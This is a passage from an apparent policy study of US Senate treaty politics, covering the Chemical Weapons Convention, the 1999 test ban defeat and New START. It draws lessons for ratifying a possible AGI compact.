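Some senators thought presidents were using agreements outside the treaty process to bypass them. By the 1970s, the Vietnam War had made Congress much less willing to trust presidents with foreign commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because of concern that presidents were increasingly bypassing the Senate, sometimes without Congress's knowledge. The act required the State Department to send Congress the text of agreements that had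 not gone to the Senate as treaties, but it did not give senators a vote on them.

Dick Clark, an Iowa Democrat, wanted to go further. Under his Treaty Powers Resolution, any agreement that made a "significant political, military, or economic commitment" to another country would count as a treaty. If a president did not submit such an agreement to the Senate, a simple majority of senators could declare that the president should have. Any senator could then object to a bill funding the agreement, and Senate rules would keep the bill off the floor.

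The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1977) records the hearings of July 1976, at which Clark read out a list of recent treaties, including ones on shrimp fishing off Brazil and the ownership of three uninhabited coral reefs. Presidents had used executive agreements for military bases in Spain and Bahrain and for the first nuclear arms deal with the Soviet Union. Clark called this "a semantic shell game". His comparison was effective, but it did not separate the arms deal, which both houses had approved by joint resolution, from the agreements on bases.

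Monroe Leigh, the State Department's legal adviser, agreed that presidents should have used treaties more often and that Congress could refuse to fund an agreement the president had made alone. But he argued that when both houses had already passed a law authorising the president to make an agreement and promise money, the Senate should not be able to undo that by a resolution of its own, which would upset the expectations of the House as well as the president.

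This was the best objection to Clark's proposal. An agreement creating a new organisation like Intelsat would have counted as a treaty under Clark's definition, even if Congress had authorised it by law. Leigh was less convincing on where to draw the line between treaties and executive agreements. Clark asked him to name one executive agreement since the Second World War that should have gone to the Senate. Leigh later declined in writing to name any, saying that no firm legal rule separated the two.

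Leigh also said that the first agreement on Spanish bases was an executive agreement because Senate leaders seemed to prefer that form. The administration had just submitted the latest renewal as a treaty, after years of pressure from senators. The choice of form evidently depended on what senators wanted as well as what presidents could get away with. The Senate never adopted Clark's resolution, and in 1978 it settled for a milder one asking the executive branch to consult the Senate about the form of important agreements.

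### What a statute adds

Clark's plan relied on most important agreements needing money, which a treaty alone cannot supply. Congress used the Bretton Woods act both to approve membership and to arrange to pay for it. A president who gets a treaty through the Senate still has to ask the House for money, and the House can refuse.

A statute can also set up the domestic institutions and rules that an agreement needs. The 1962 act created Comsat, arranged the sale of its shares and set rules for when American regulators should license a competitor, which a treaty clause could not easily have done. It did this before other governments had agreed to anything, so they could see that the United States was able to do its part.

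Advance approval has a drawback, though. Congress knew much less about Intelsat in 1962 than it knew about the WTO in 1994, and it left the president free to concede things that legislators might have refused. The Bretton Woods act avoided this problem by requiring new legislation for particular changes. A statute authorising an AGI compact could likewise require new legislation to change voting shares or admit a new founder.

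Sending an AGI compact to the Senate as a treaty would add a two-thirds vote, and both houses would still need to pass a law. The main reason to do so would be political, because senators who think a president has gone around them can still withhold money, and they can start a dispute over it with fewer than the 34 votes needed to block a treaty.

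## The Chemical Weapons Convention, which let foreign inspectors into American companies

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the treaty needed (Voteview, *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, 1997). Both houses also had to pass an ordinary law before international inspectors could enter an unwilling company's factory. Congress used that law to take back some of the treaty's concessions.

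### The ban and the inspections

Ronald Reagan's administration began work on the treaty, and George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, a week before he left office. Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Member countries may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy their existing stocks and weapons plants. The original deadline for destroying them was April 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman 2001), a Congressional Research Service brief.

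The ban required little change from the United States. In the early 1980s the Defense Department had declared about 90 percent of the American stockpile obsolete, and in 1985 Congress ordered its destruction. By 1997 the deadline under American law was the end of 2004, which was earlier than the treaty's deadline. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States had also ruled out responding to an Iraqi chemical attack with chemical weapons. The treaty's main effect on American weapons was to stop later governments from reversing these decisions without breaking or leaving the agreement.

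Inspection was the heavier sovereignty cost. The treaty set up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It also sorted dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their importance for weapons and their peaceful uses. The first includes nerve agents such as sarin, and the third includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which have many industrial uses. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities have to report on them every year. The OPCW can then check in two ways:

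- Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared. Inspectors visit weapons depots and destruction plants systematically and keep monitoring instruments there. At civilian chemical plants the frequency depends on the chemicals and quantities, and inspectors choose some plants at random.
- Challenge inspections can cover any other site, public or private. One member asks the OPCW to look at a suspicious place in another member's territory, and inspectors arrive at short notice.

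### Searches, trade secrets and cheating

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In a routine inspection, foreign officials would enter a private factory without suspecting a violation. If the owner refused, the government would need a constitutional way to get them in, or the United States would break the treaty.

An inspector might also learn how a firm made a product and pass the information to a competitor. Bowman notes that losing a trade secret this way might itself count as a "seizure". Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, told the Senate that inspectors from Iran would probably be looking for classified or confidential business information (Congressional Record, 1997).

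Other opponents thought the treaty would fail because Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed it, and because a small workshop could make lethal agents with simple equipment. Bowman reports that supporters and critics agreed that inspectors would not find every hidden stockpile or factory. Critics feared the treaty would create a false sense of security. Supporters replied that it would make cheating riskier, and that without it a secret weapons programme would break no rule. Doubts about detecting violations also counted against the test ban treaty, which the Senate defeated in 1999.

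The two complaints conflicted, because giving inspectors more freedom to find hidden weapons would also have given them more freedom to find trade secrets.

### The cancelled vote of 1996

In April 1996 the Foreign Relations Committee voted 13 to 5 to send the treaty to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The committee's report, *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, recommended consent with seven conditions and eleven declarations. Senators planned to vote in mid-September, during the presidential campaign.

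On 11 September Bob Dole, who had left the Senate to run against Clinton, said he would support the treaty only if American intelligence had high confidence of detecting violations and membership was truly global, including Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. Supporters expected amendments that would make both requirements conditions of joining. Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that no intelligence chief could promise high confidence, because chemical weapons are easy to make in small spaces. He also thought that waiting for hostile states to join would give them influence over the United States, according to the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996).

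Supporters were not sure they had two thirds of the votes, so they cancelled the vote on 12 September. This avoided a public defeat and gave them time to negotiate.

### The bargain with Jesse Helms

Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the committee's Republican chairman, still opposed the treaty in January 1997. He wrote to Trent Lott, the majority leader, that Clinton should first reorganise the foreign policy agencies, press for reform of the United Nations and submit changes to other arms control treaties for the Senate's consent. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, objected to linking these demands to the treaty.

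The administration nevertheless made concessions. It announced that it would consolidate the agencies at about the time Helms agreed to let the treaty reach the floor. The Congressional Research Service study for the Senate recounts that the administration also promised to submit two arms control agreements it had hoped to settle without a two-thirds vote. One adjusted limits on Russian forces in Europe, and the Senate approved it unanimously that May. The other, on missile defence, had not reached the Senate by November 2000.

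The concessions secured a floor vote on the treaty, without which the Senate could not have approved it, however many senators were in favour. Helms did not promise to vote for it himself. The Senate removed the treaty from his committee on 23 April (Congressional Record), and he led the case against it on the floor.

### Twenty-eight conditions kept, five removed

Negotiators from the White House and the Senate agreed on 28 conditions, which senators adopted together. When debate began, the resolution of ratification also contained five conditions on which the negotiators could not agree. The treaty's supporters needed only a simple majority to remove each one, and they removed all five.

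| Condition | Demand | Supporters' objection |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Russia must ratify first and meet other terms | Russian hardliners could keep the United States out |
| 30 | China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and state sponsors of terrorism must ratify first | The most hostile governments would decide when the United States joined |
| 31 | No inspectors from countries such as Iran | It would undermine the treaty, though it would not prevent ratification |
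| 32 | Members must delete Article X, on help against chemical attack, and amend Article XI, on trade in chemicals | Any one member could veto the changes |
| 33 | The president must certify high confidence in detecting violations | Nobody could honestly certify this |

Later events support the first two objections. Russia's parliament postponed ratification the day after the Senate vote (RFE/RL 1997), so condition 29 would have kept the United States out of the treaty when it took effect. By November 2001 Russia, China and Iran had ratified, but the other four countries named in condition 30 had not even signed.

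The 28 agreed conditions were almost as long as the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Many required reports to Congress, but several changed how the United States would take part. The U.S. Senate (1997) capped regular annual US dues at $25 million, adjusted for inflation. If an OPCW employee leaked an American company's secrets and the organisation protected them from prosecution, the United States would withhold half its dues. Another condition let American forces keep using tear gas in certain military operations, although the treaty forbids it "as a method of warfare". Clinton (1997) announced agreement on tear gas and search warrants only in the week before the vote.

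The treaty bans reservations. Senators claimed a constitutional right to attach them anyway, but wrote conditions that bound only the president. These conditions took effect as soon as Clinton agreed to them, unlike Henry Cabot Lodge's terms for joining the League, which other governments had to accept. Clinton agreed on 25 April, the day he ratified the treaty, in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton, 1997).

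During the debate, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, compared the Clinton administration's approach with Woodrow Wilson's in 1919. He said Wilson could have brought the United States into the League of Nations with a few concessions, while Clinton's officials had spent a month negotiating with Helms and Lott.

### Industry, the deadline and Bob Dole

Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats, so at least 29 of them must have voted for the treaty. The chemical industry's support made that easier. In 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association told senators that its industry "unequivocally supports" the treaty, and 53 senior executives signed a letter in favour. The association's members had helped to write the inspection procedures, and inspectors had tested them at commercial plants. A second association, whose 260 members were mostly small firms, also supported the treaty.

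Opponents warned that the treaty would burden businesses heavily, and Bowman cites estimates that up to 10,000 firms would have to report or undergo inspection. The Chemical Manufacturers Association expected about 2,000 sites to report. More than 90 percent would file a two-page form once a year, and about 200 would give more detail and might be inspected. The association had an interest in making the burden look manageable, but its members would have had to bear it. Their support made it harder for senators to oppose the treaty on their behalf.

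The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty. Members had to restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that had not joined, and Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, told the Senate that American manufacturers could lose as much as $600 million in sales. Industry may therefore be a less reliable ally for an AGI compact, unless AI companies would also lose markets if the United States stayed out.

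The treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, with or without the United States. The United States could join later, but it would then have no seat on the OPCW's executive council for at least a year, while the council was settling how inspections would work. No American could become an inspector until the United States joined. Spring (1997), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the deadline artificial and blamed the administration for it.

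Every living chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from the previous twenty years supported ratification, as did former presidents Bush and Gerald Ford. By the day of the vote Dole did too, even though the Senate removed conditions 30 and 33, which closely resembled the tests he had set in 1996. The agreed conditions may have satisfied him, or he may have felt freer once he was no longer running against Clinton. Republicans who wanted to vote yes could now cite the support of a man whose doubts had helped to stop the treaty seven months earlier.

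### What the 1998 law took back

In May 1997, a month after consenting to the treaty, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to carry it out. But the treaty's supporters disliked several provisions that the Judiciary Committee had added, and hoped to remove them when the two houses reconciled their versions. They never got the chance, because the House copied the Senate's text unchanged, first into a bill on Iran that Clinton vetoed for other reasons and then into a large spending law that he signed in October 1998.

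The most important addition lets the president refuse any inspection in the country that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" (U.S. Code, *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). This power was not among the 28 conditions. Bowman notes that the treaty doesn't permit members to refuse inspections, so a president who used the power could put the United States in breach. Critics expected other governments to copy the provision. As of April 2002, nobody had introduced a bill to change it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

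The law also forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory, a ban that one of the Senate's conditions had already required. Other members therefore have to trust an analysis done in the country under inspection.

The warrant rules carried out another condition. An owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW chose it properly. The government doesn't need to suspect the owner of a crime. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause, so another country's suspicions might not be enough to let inspectors in if the owner objects.

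The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also protects companies in a way that does not restrict the inspectors. A firm that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the American government for compensation. If the firm makes a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it. Critics thought this would invite unfounded claims.

Until the law passed, the government could not collect all the information it needed from private companies, so the United States missed the deadline for its full industrial declarations and was technically violating the treaty. Twenty-eight other members were also late.

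### Nuclear inspections and the security exclusion

The United States had already accepted some international inspection of nuclear sites. In 1957 the Senate consented to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Moynihan called such inspections "an unheard of compromise of traditional sovereignty", but the United States compromised less because it was allowed nuclear weapons and opened its civilian sites voluntarily. In 2004 the Senate consented to an Additional Protocol that gave the agency more information and wider access.

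The American version of the protocol has a national security exclusion that lets the government keep inspectors away from activities of direct importance to national security. Because the exclusion is part of the agreement, using it does not violate the agreement, whereas a president who refused a chemical weapons inspection would have only American law to rely on. Negotiators who expect Congress to insist on such an exception would probably do better to write it into the agreement, though other members might then want the same right.

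### How much inspection remained, and whether it worked

Routine inspections remained largely intact. Inspectors can examine buildings, equipment and records that bear on compliance, but not prices, personnel files or research data unless the treaty requires access to them. The warrant rules allow for up to 20 routine inspections a year of plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's third list or unlisted organic chemicals.

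The challenge inspection ended up much weaker, because a judge might refuse a warrant if an owner objected, and the president could block any inspection. In 1996 the Commerce Department predicted that such inspections would be rare and aimed mostly at military sites, where a president would be most likely to cite national security. No member requested a challenge inspection of any country in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how an American refusal would turn out.

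The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. A 1999 study for the Defense Department had estimated the chance of meeting that deadline at less than 1 percent. The main obstacles were environmental permits and local opposition to burning the weapons, both of which would have caused delays even without a treaty.

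Finding undeclared weapons has been harder, as both sides expected. In the 1990s American officials suspected Russia of hiding work on new nerve agents. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, Britain accused Russia of using one of these agents in the English city of Salisbury. A challenge inspection might have exposed such a programme, but no government had asked for one.

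## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and New START, a defeat and a success in nuclear arms control

Two and a half years after approving the chemical weapons treaty, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have permanently banned nuclear test explosions. The vote on 13 October 1999 was 48 in favour and 51 against. On 22 December 2010, the Senate voted 71 to 26 to approve New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

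Bill Clinton submitted the test ban and Barack Obama submitted New START. Both Democratic presidents needed Republican votes, but Clinton needed far more. Democrats held 45 seats in 1999, so with everyone voting the test ban needed 22 other senators. In December 2010 Democrats and their independent allies held 58 seats, so New START needed nine Republicans.

### A ban with no end date

Clinton was the first leader to sign the test ban, in September 1996. It bars members from exploding nuclear devices for military or civilian purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The ban has no end date, but a member can leave if its "supreme national interests" require it.

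The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, over half of them American. The United States had observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992, so joining would not have changed its conduct. The treaty would have barred later presidents from testing unless they first withdrew from it, and it would have held countries that had tested much less to the same ban.

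The treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world, and members could request an on-site inspection if something suspicious happened. But it takes effect only when 44 named countries, including the United States, have all ratified it, so the Senate's approval was necessary but not enough to bring it into force.

### Small tests and ageing warheads

Much of the 1999 debate was about whether the United States could detect cheating. Critics said the Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was secretly setting off small explosions at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that Clinton admitted such tests were hard to detect but argued that the treaty's monitoring stations and inspections would help. William Cohen, the secretary of defense, and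 General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that a test small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily. Their argument was probably more convincing for a country trying to build its first large weapon than for Russia, which might have used a small test to check something it already understood fairly well.

The other dispute was over whether American warheads would remain reliable without test explosions. Under a ban, the government would have to rely on its "stockpile stewardship" programme, which cost $4.5 billion a year and used other experiments and research to judge whether ageing weapons still worked. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, testified that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without testing, and that the programme would not be fully operational for another ten years. He particularly objected to a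 permanent ban.

Both sides could quote the directors of the three weapons laboratories. On 7 October the directors told the Armed Services Committee that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the programme would succeed. When Senator Carl Levin of Michigan pressed them, they said they supported the treaty as long as the programme was fully funded and the Senate adopted six safeguards. The next day they said in a joint statement that they were confident a well-funded programme could maintain the deterrent.

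Clinton had set out the six safeguards in 1995. The first five committed the United States to funding the stewardship programme, keeping its laboratories staffed, staying ready to resume testing, and improving its monitoring and intelligence. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. This was a reasonable answer to Schlesinger, but it offered little reassurance to senators who doubted that any future president would break up a worldwide ban over a technical judgement.

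Past and present chairmen of the Joint Chiefs also backed the treaty, as did 32 Nobel laureates in physics. But the administration's witnesses on weapons reliability could only say they were confident, not offer a guarantee, while the treaty required a permanent commitment.

### Twelve days in October 1999

In 1997 the administration had bargained with Jesse Helms to get the chemical weapons treaty out of his committee, but it had no such deal for the test ban. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms to hold hearings, and he refused. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota then threatened to hold up other Senate business until the treaty reached the floor.

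Trent Lott, the majority leader, surprised the Democrats by offering a vote almost immediately, confident that Republicans had the votes to defeat the treaty. The Democrats believed the alternative was no vote until the next Congress, and on 1 October they reluctantly agreed. The Senate would skip the Foreign Relations Committee's usual review, debate for 18 hours and vote on 12 October, though the vote came a day later. Each party's leaders could offer only one amendment to the resolution of ratification, which left very little room to negotiate conditions like those that had helped to pass the chemical weapons treaty.

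Senators held three days of hearings on the test ban treaty, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. The White House pointed out that the committee had held 23 days of hearings on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and 19 on the first START treaty. Its complaint about the short hearings was fair, though Democrats had accepted the schedule.

By 5 October Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, knew the treaty would fail and were discussing how to postpone the vote. Lott wanted Clinton to ask for a delay and promise not to bring the treaty back while he was president. Clinton asked for the delay in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. Daschle then pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", by which he meant new nuclear tests in South Asia. Lott tentatively accepted.

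The Senate had fixed the date by unanimous consent, however, so any one senator could prevent a change. Helms, James Inhofe, Jon Kyl and Robert Smith wanted the treaty defeated and refused to postpone it. Sixty-two senators, including at least 17 Republicans, had signed a letter saying they preferred a delay. A motion to set the treaty aside needed only a simple majority, but Lott did not release Republicans to support it. It failed 45 to 55 because the Republicans who had signed the letter put loyalty to their leader ahead of their stated preference.

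The treaty itself then fell at least 18 votes short. Four Republicans supported it, and Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, voted "present". Three Republicans who had signed the letter, Richard Lugar, John Warner and Pete Domenici, voted against it.

The hurried timetable turned a likely failure into a public defeat, but it probably didn't create the opposition. Clinton complained that many Republicans had committed themselves before hearing a witness, and Lott more or less agreed, saying that his side had "been doing our work". More hearings might have changed some minds among the 62, but even with the support of all 62, the treaty would have fallen five votes short.

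Allied governments also intervened too late. On 8 October Jacques Chirac, Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder, the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, published a joint appeal to the Senate in the New York Times, but it had no visible effect. Allies who want an AGI compact would probably need to talk to senators long before anyone schedules a vote.

### What New START limited

New START replaced the first START treaty, which had expired on 5 December 2009. The first treaty, signed in 1991, let the United States and the Soviet Union keep 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers, and gave each side's inspectors access to the other's bases. A simpler treaty of 2002 had set a lower limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but relied on START for inspections.

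Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) sets out three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

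New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two governments also exchanged data, notified each other of changes and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by five years.

New START required only modest reductions. Warheads in storage did not count toward its limits, and Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that the United States would keep roughly 3,500 of them. This made the treaty easier to accept, because the military could put stored warheads back on missiles if relations with Russia collapsed or a type of weapon failed.

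General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, supported New START. Without it, he told senators, Russia would face no limits and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing". His planners would have to guess, and might buy too few weapons or too many. By December, American inspectors had been absent from Russia for more than a year, a senator said in the Congressional Record (2010). At least seven former commanders of the nuclear forces also supported the treaty, according to another speech in the Congressional Record.

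The Senate had New START for seven months. Two committees held hearings, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution by 14 to 4 on 16 September (Woolf 2010, *The New START Treaty*). On 15 December the full Senate voted 66 to 32 to take up the treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, nine Republicans voted to proceed, exactly the number whose votes the treaty would need for approval if no senator was absent. Democrats had lost seats in the November elections, so approval would have required more Republican votes if the Senate had waited until January.

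The Senate debated New START for eight days. Isaacs and Reif, in *New START Debate*, compare the months of effort to a roller coaster, and the outcome seems to have been uncertain until near the end. On 21 December the Senate voted 67 to 28 to end debate, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *U.S. Senate ratifies new arms reduction pact with Russia* (2010).

Some opponents still said the Senate was moving too fast on New START. Mike Enzi of Wyoming complained that the full Senate had previously had more than a year to consider treaties of this importance, and that he had not seen the full negotiating record. Democrats had made a similar complaint about the test ban treaty in 1999, although senators had only days to consider that treaty and had months for New START. A complaint about haste is therefore weak evidence that more time would have changed a senator's vote.

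### Money for weapons, words on missile defence

In return for New START, Republicans wanted more spending on the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons, and an assurance that the treaty would not restrict missile defence. They got both, mostly through the resolution of ratification. The committee had recommended 10 conditions, and the Senate approved 14. The approved text is in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

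The resolution committed the United States to funding the weapons complex at or above the level in a ten-year plan that Congress had already required the president to produce. If Congress later provided less, the president had 60 days to propose a remedy and to say whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. Before ratifying, he also had to certify that he intended to speed up the design of a plutonium building and a uranium building, and to modernise or replace America's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers.

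Both houses still had to approve the money, but the conditions made it embarrassing for Obama to ask for less. Corker also told the Senate that members of the Appropriations Committee had written a letter in support.

The argument about missile defence was mainly about non-binding statements. New START restricted defences only by barring both countries from converting missile launchers to hold interceptors or using interceptor launchers for offensive missiles. But its preamble mentioned a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its own missiles. Some senators feared that a future president would limit missile defences to keep Russia in the treaty.

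Obama wrote to the Senate on 18 December promising to deploy all four phases of a planned missile defence system in Europe. On the last day of debate, senators accepted an amendment by Corker, John McCain and Joseph Lieberman. It required Obama to certify that the United States would keep improving its missile defences, and to tell Russia so when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification. He also had to say that these improvements would not justify Russia's withdrawal from the treaty. According to the Congressional Record, John Kerry, who managed the debate for the Democrats, thought the amendment unnecessary but accepted it because it described what the administration was already doing.

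The amendment required almost no concession from Obama. It didn't change the treaty, so he did not have to reopen negotiations with Russia, and it acknowledged that Russia could still leave. It also let Republicans describe their vote as a vote for missile defence. Corker said he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010".

McCain voted against the treaty anyway. So did Kyl, who had helped to block a postponement in 1999 and whose amendment on modernisation the Senate had also accepted. Corker and Johnny Isakson of Georgia voted for it. In the Congressional Record (2010), Isakson credited the committee's leaders with an accommodating process and with amendments that settled the "two contentious points". The concessions seem to have worked more by giving other Republicans reasons they could cite for supporting the treaty than by winning over the toughest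 negotiators. Helms had likewise bargained over the chemical weapons treaty and then opposed it.

### Why one treaty passed and the other failed

| | Test ban, 1999 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | No nuclear explosions | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years, plus one extension of five |
| Main checks | Monitoring stations, with inspections once in force | 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data |
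| Hearings | Three days | Spread over several months |
| Republican votes in favour | 4 | 13 |
| Result | 48 to 51 | 71 to 26 |

The number of Democratic seats explains much of the difference in outcome. With only 45 Democrats in the Senate, New START would have needed nine more Republican votes than it got. But Republicans also controlled the Senate that approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, so a Democratic president could get a treaty through a Republican Senate, at least before Clinton's impeachment trial in early 1999 made relations worse.

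Of the nineteen senators who voted against the test ban and then voted on New START eleven years later, seven supported the second treaty: Robert Bennett, Thad Cochran, Susan Collins, Judd Gregg, Richard Lugar, Olympia Snowe and George Voinovich. The Senate had more Democrats by then, which made approval possible, but the treaty still depended on these seven Republicans. If all of them had opposed it, the vote would have been 64 to 33, one short of two thirds.

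Duration probably explains only a small part of the difference in outcome. Schlesinger's objection to a permanent ban was serious, and a ten-year treaty avoids it. But the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, which is also permanent. Its permanence mattered less because the United States no longer wanted the weapons, whereas in 1999 many senators thought the country might need to test nuclear weapons again.

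Verification probably mattered more. New START restricted large objects that inspectors could visit and count, and Americans had done this for fifteen years under START. The test ban depended on distinguishing a small nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast, often from far away. But Enzi noted that James Baker, a former secretary of state, had called New START's checks weaker than those in the first START treaty. Senators had also approved the chemical weapons treaty although both sides expected inspectors to miss some hidden weapons. The Senate could approve a treaty with imperfect checks when enough senators thought the country would be worse off without the treaty.

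The biggest difference was what the United States stood to lose by refusing. Rejecting the test ban left the American moratorium in place, and Clinton confirmed it within hours of the vote. George W. Bush, then the leading Republican candidate for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. Republicans could therefore avoid a permanent duty without causing an immediate return to testing. Rejecting New START would have left Russia with no binding limits on its forces and kept American inspectors out. American companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty. An AGI compact among allies would not limit a rival such as China, so its supporters could not use Chilton's argument and would need to show some other loss from refusing.

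The effect of preparation is hard to separate from that of the side payments, because the months of hearings gave Republicans time to ask for concessions and Obama time to grant them. In 1999 Clinton offered six safeguards that had been his policy for four years, under rules that allowed almost no bargaining. He may not have been able to win another 18 votes with any concessions, but several of the seven who changed sides might have been open to an offer like Obama's, which Clinton never had the chance to make.

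### Testing since the defeat

The moratorium outlasted the treaty's defeat. As of October 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. By then 188 countries had signed the test ban, but it had not taken effect because it still lacked nine of the ratifications it needs. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

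American policy has nevertheless become less certain. In October 2025 Donald Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said Trump was prepared to resume nuclear testing, according to The Washington Times (2026).

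The administration says that Russia and China have tested in secret. China's alleged test was in June 2020 at Lop Nur, in the country's west. American officials believe the Chinese set off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock, a technique known as decoupling. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia and China deny the accusations. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data on the 2020 event inconclusive. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026).

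Both sides of the 1999 debate can find support in this dispute. Opponents said small tests might go undetected, and data from the world's monitoring network have not been enough to determine what happened in 2020. Supporters said on-site inspections would help, and none are available because the treaty is not in force. The Senate is only partly responsible for that, since China would also have to ratify the treaty.

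In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports that experts expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and to use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. A moratorium is a policy, so a president can end it without withdrawing from a treaty. Senate approval in 1999 would not have brought the test ban into force, but it would probably have made resuming tests harder to justify.

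### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011, and the two governments extended it in 2021, the only extension it allowed. Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023. It expired on 5 February 2026, as DiNanno (2026) confirmed the next day at a disarmament conference in Geneva.

Russia had offered to keep observing New START's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Russia's behaviour since 2023 meant the United States would be binding itself alone (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). He also said that real arms control was impossible without China, whose arsenal was growing quickly (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026). Rubio's first point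 was a good reason to distrust a Russian promise but a weaker reason to refuse one, since the United States could have dropped a voluntary limit whenever it liked.

Senators had raised both of the administration's main complaints in 2010. They had asked the president to reconsider the treaty if another country's arsenal grew dangerously, and to seek talks on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. These conditions helped Obama win votes, but they could not make Russia negotiate, and no agreement on the shorter-range weapons followed. In 2026 DiNanno called Russia's lead in those weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

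No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States or Russia may have. In mid-February a State Department official denied that the two countries had even an informal "gentleman's agreement" to keep to the old limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. By late September talks on a replacement had not begun, and the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

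On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the meeting "a historic embarrassment". Any treaty from such talks would need many Senate Democrats' votes.

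## The Law of the Sea Convention and the Disabilities Convention, stopped by a minority

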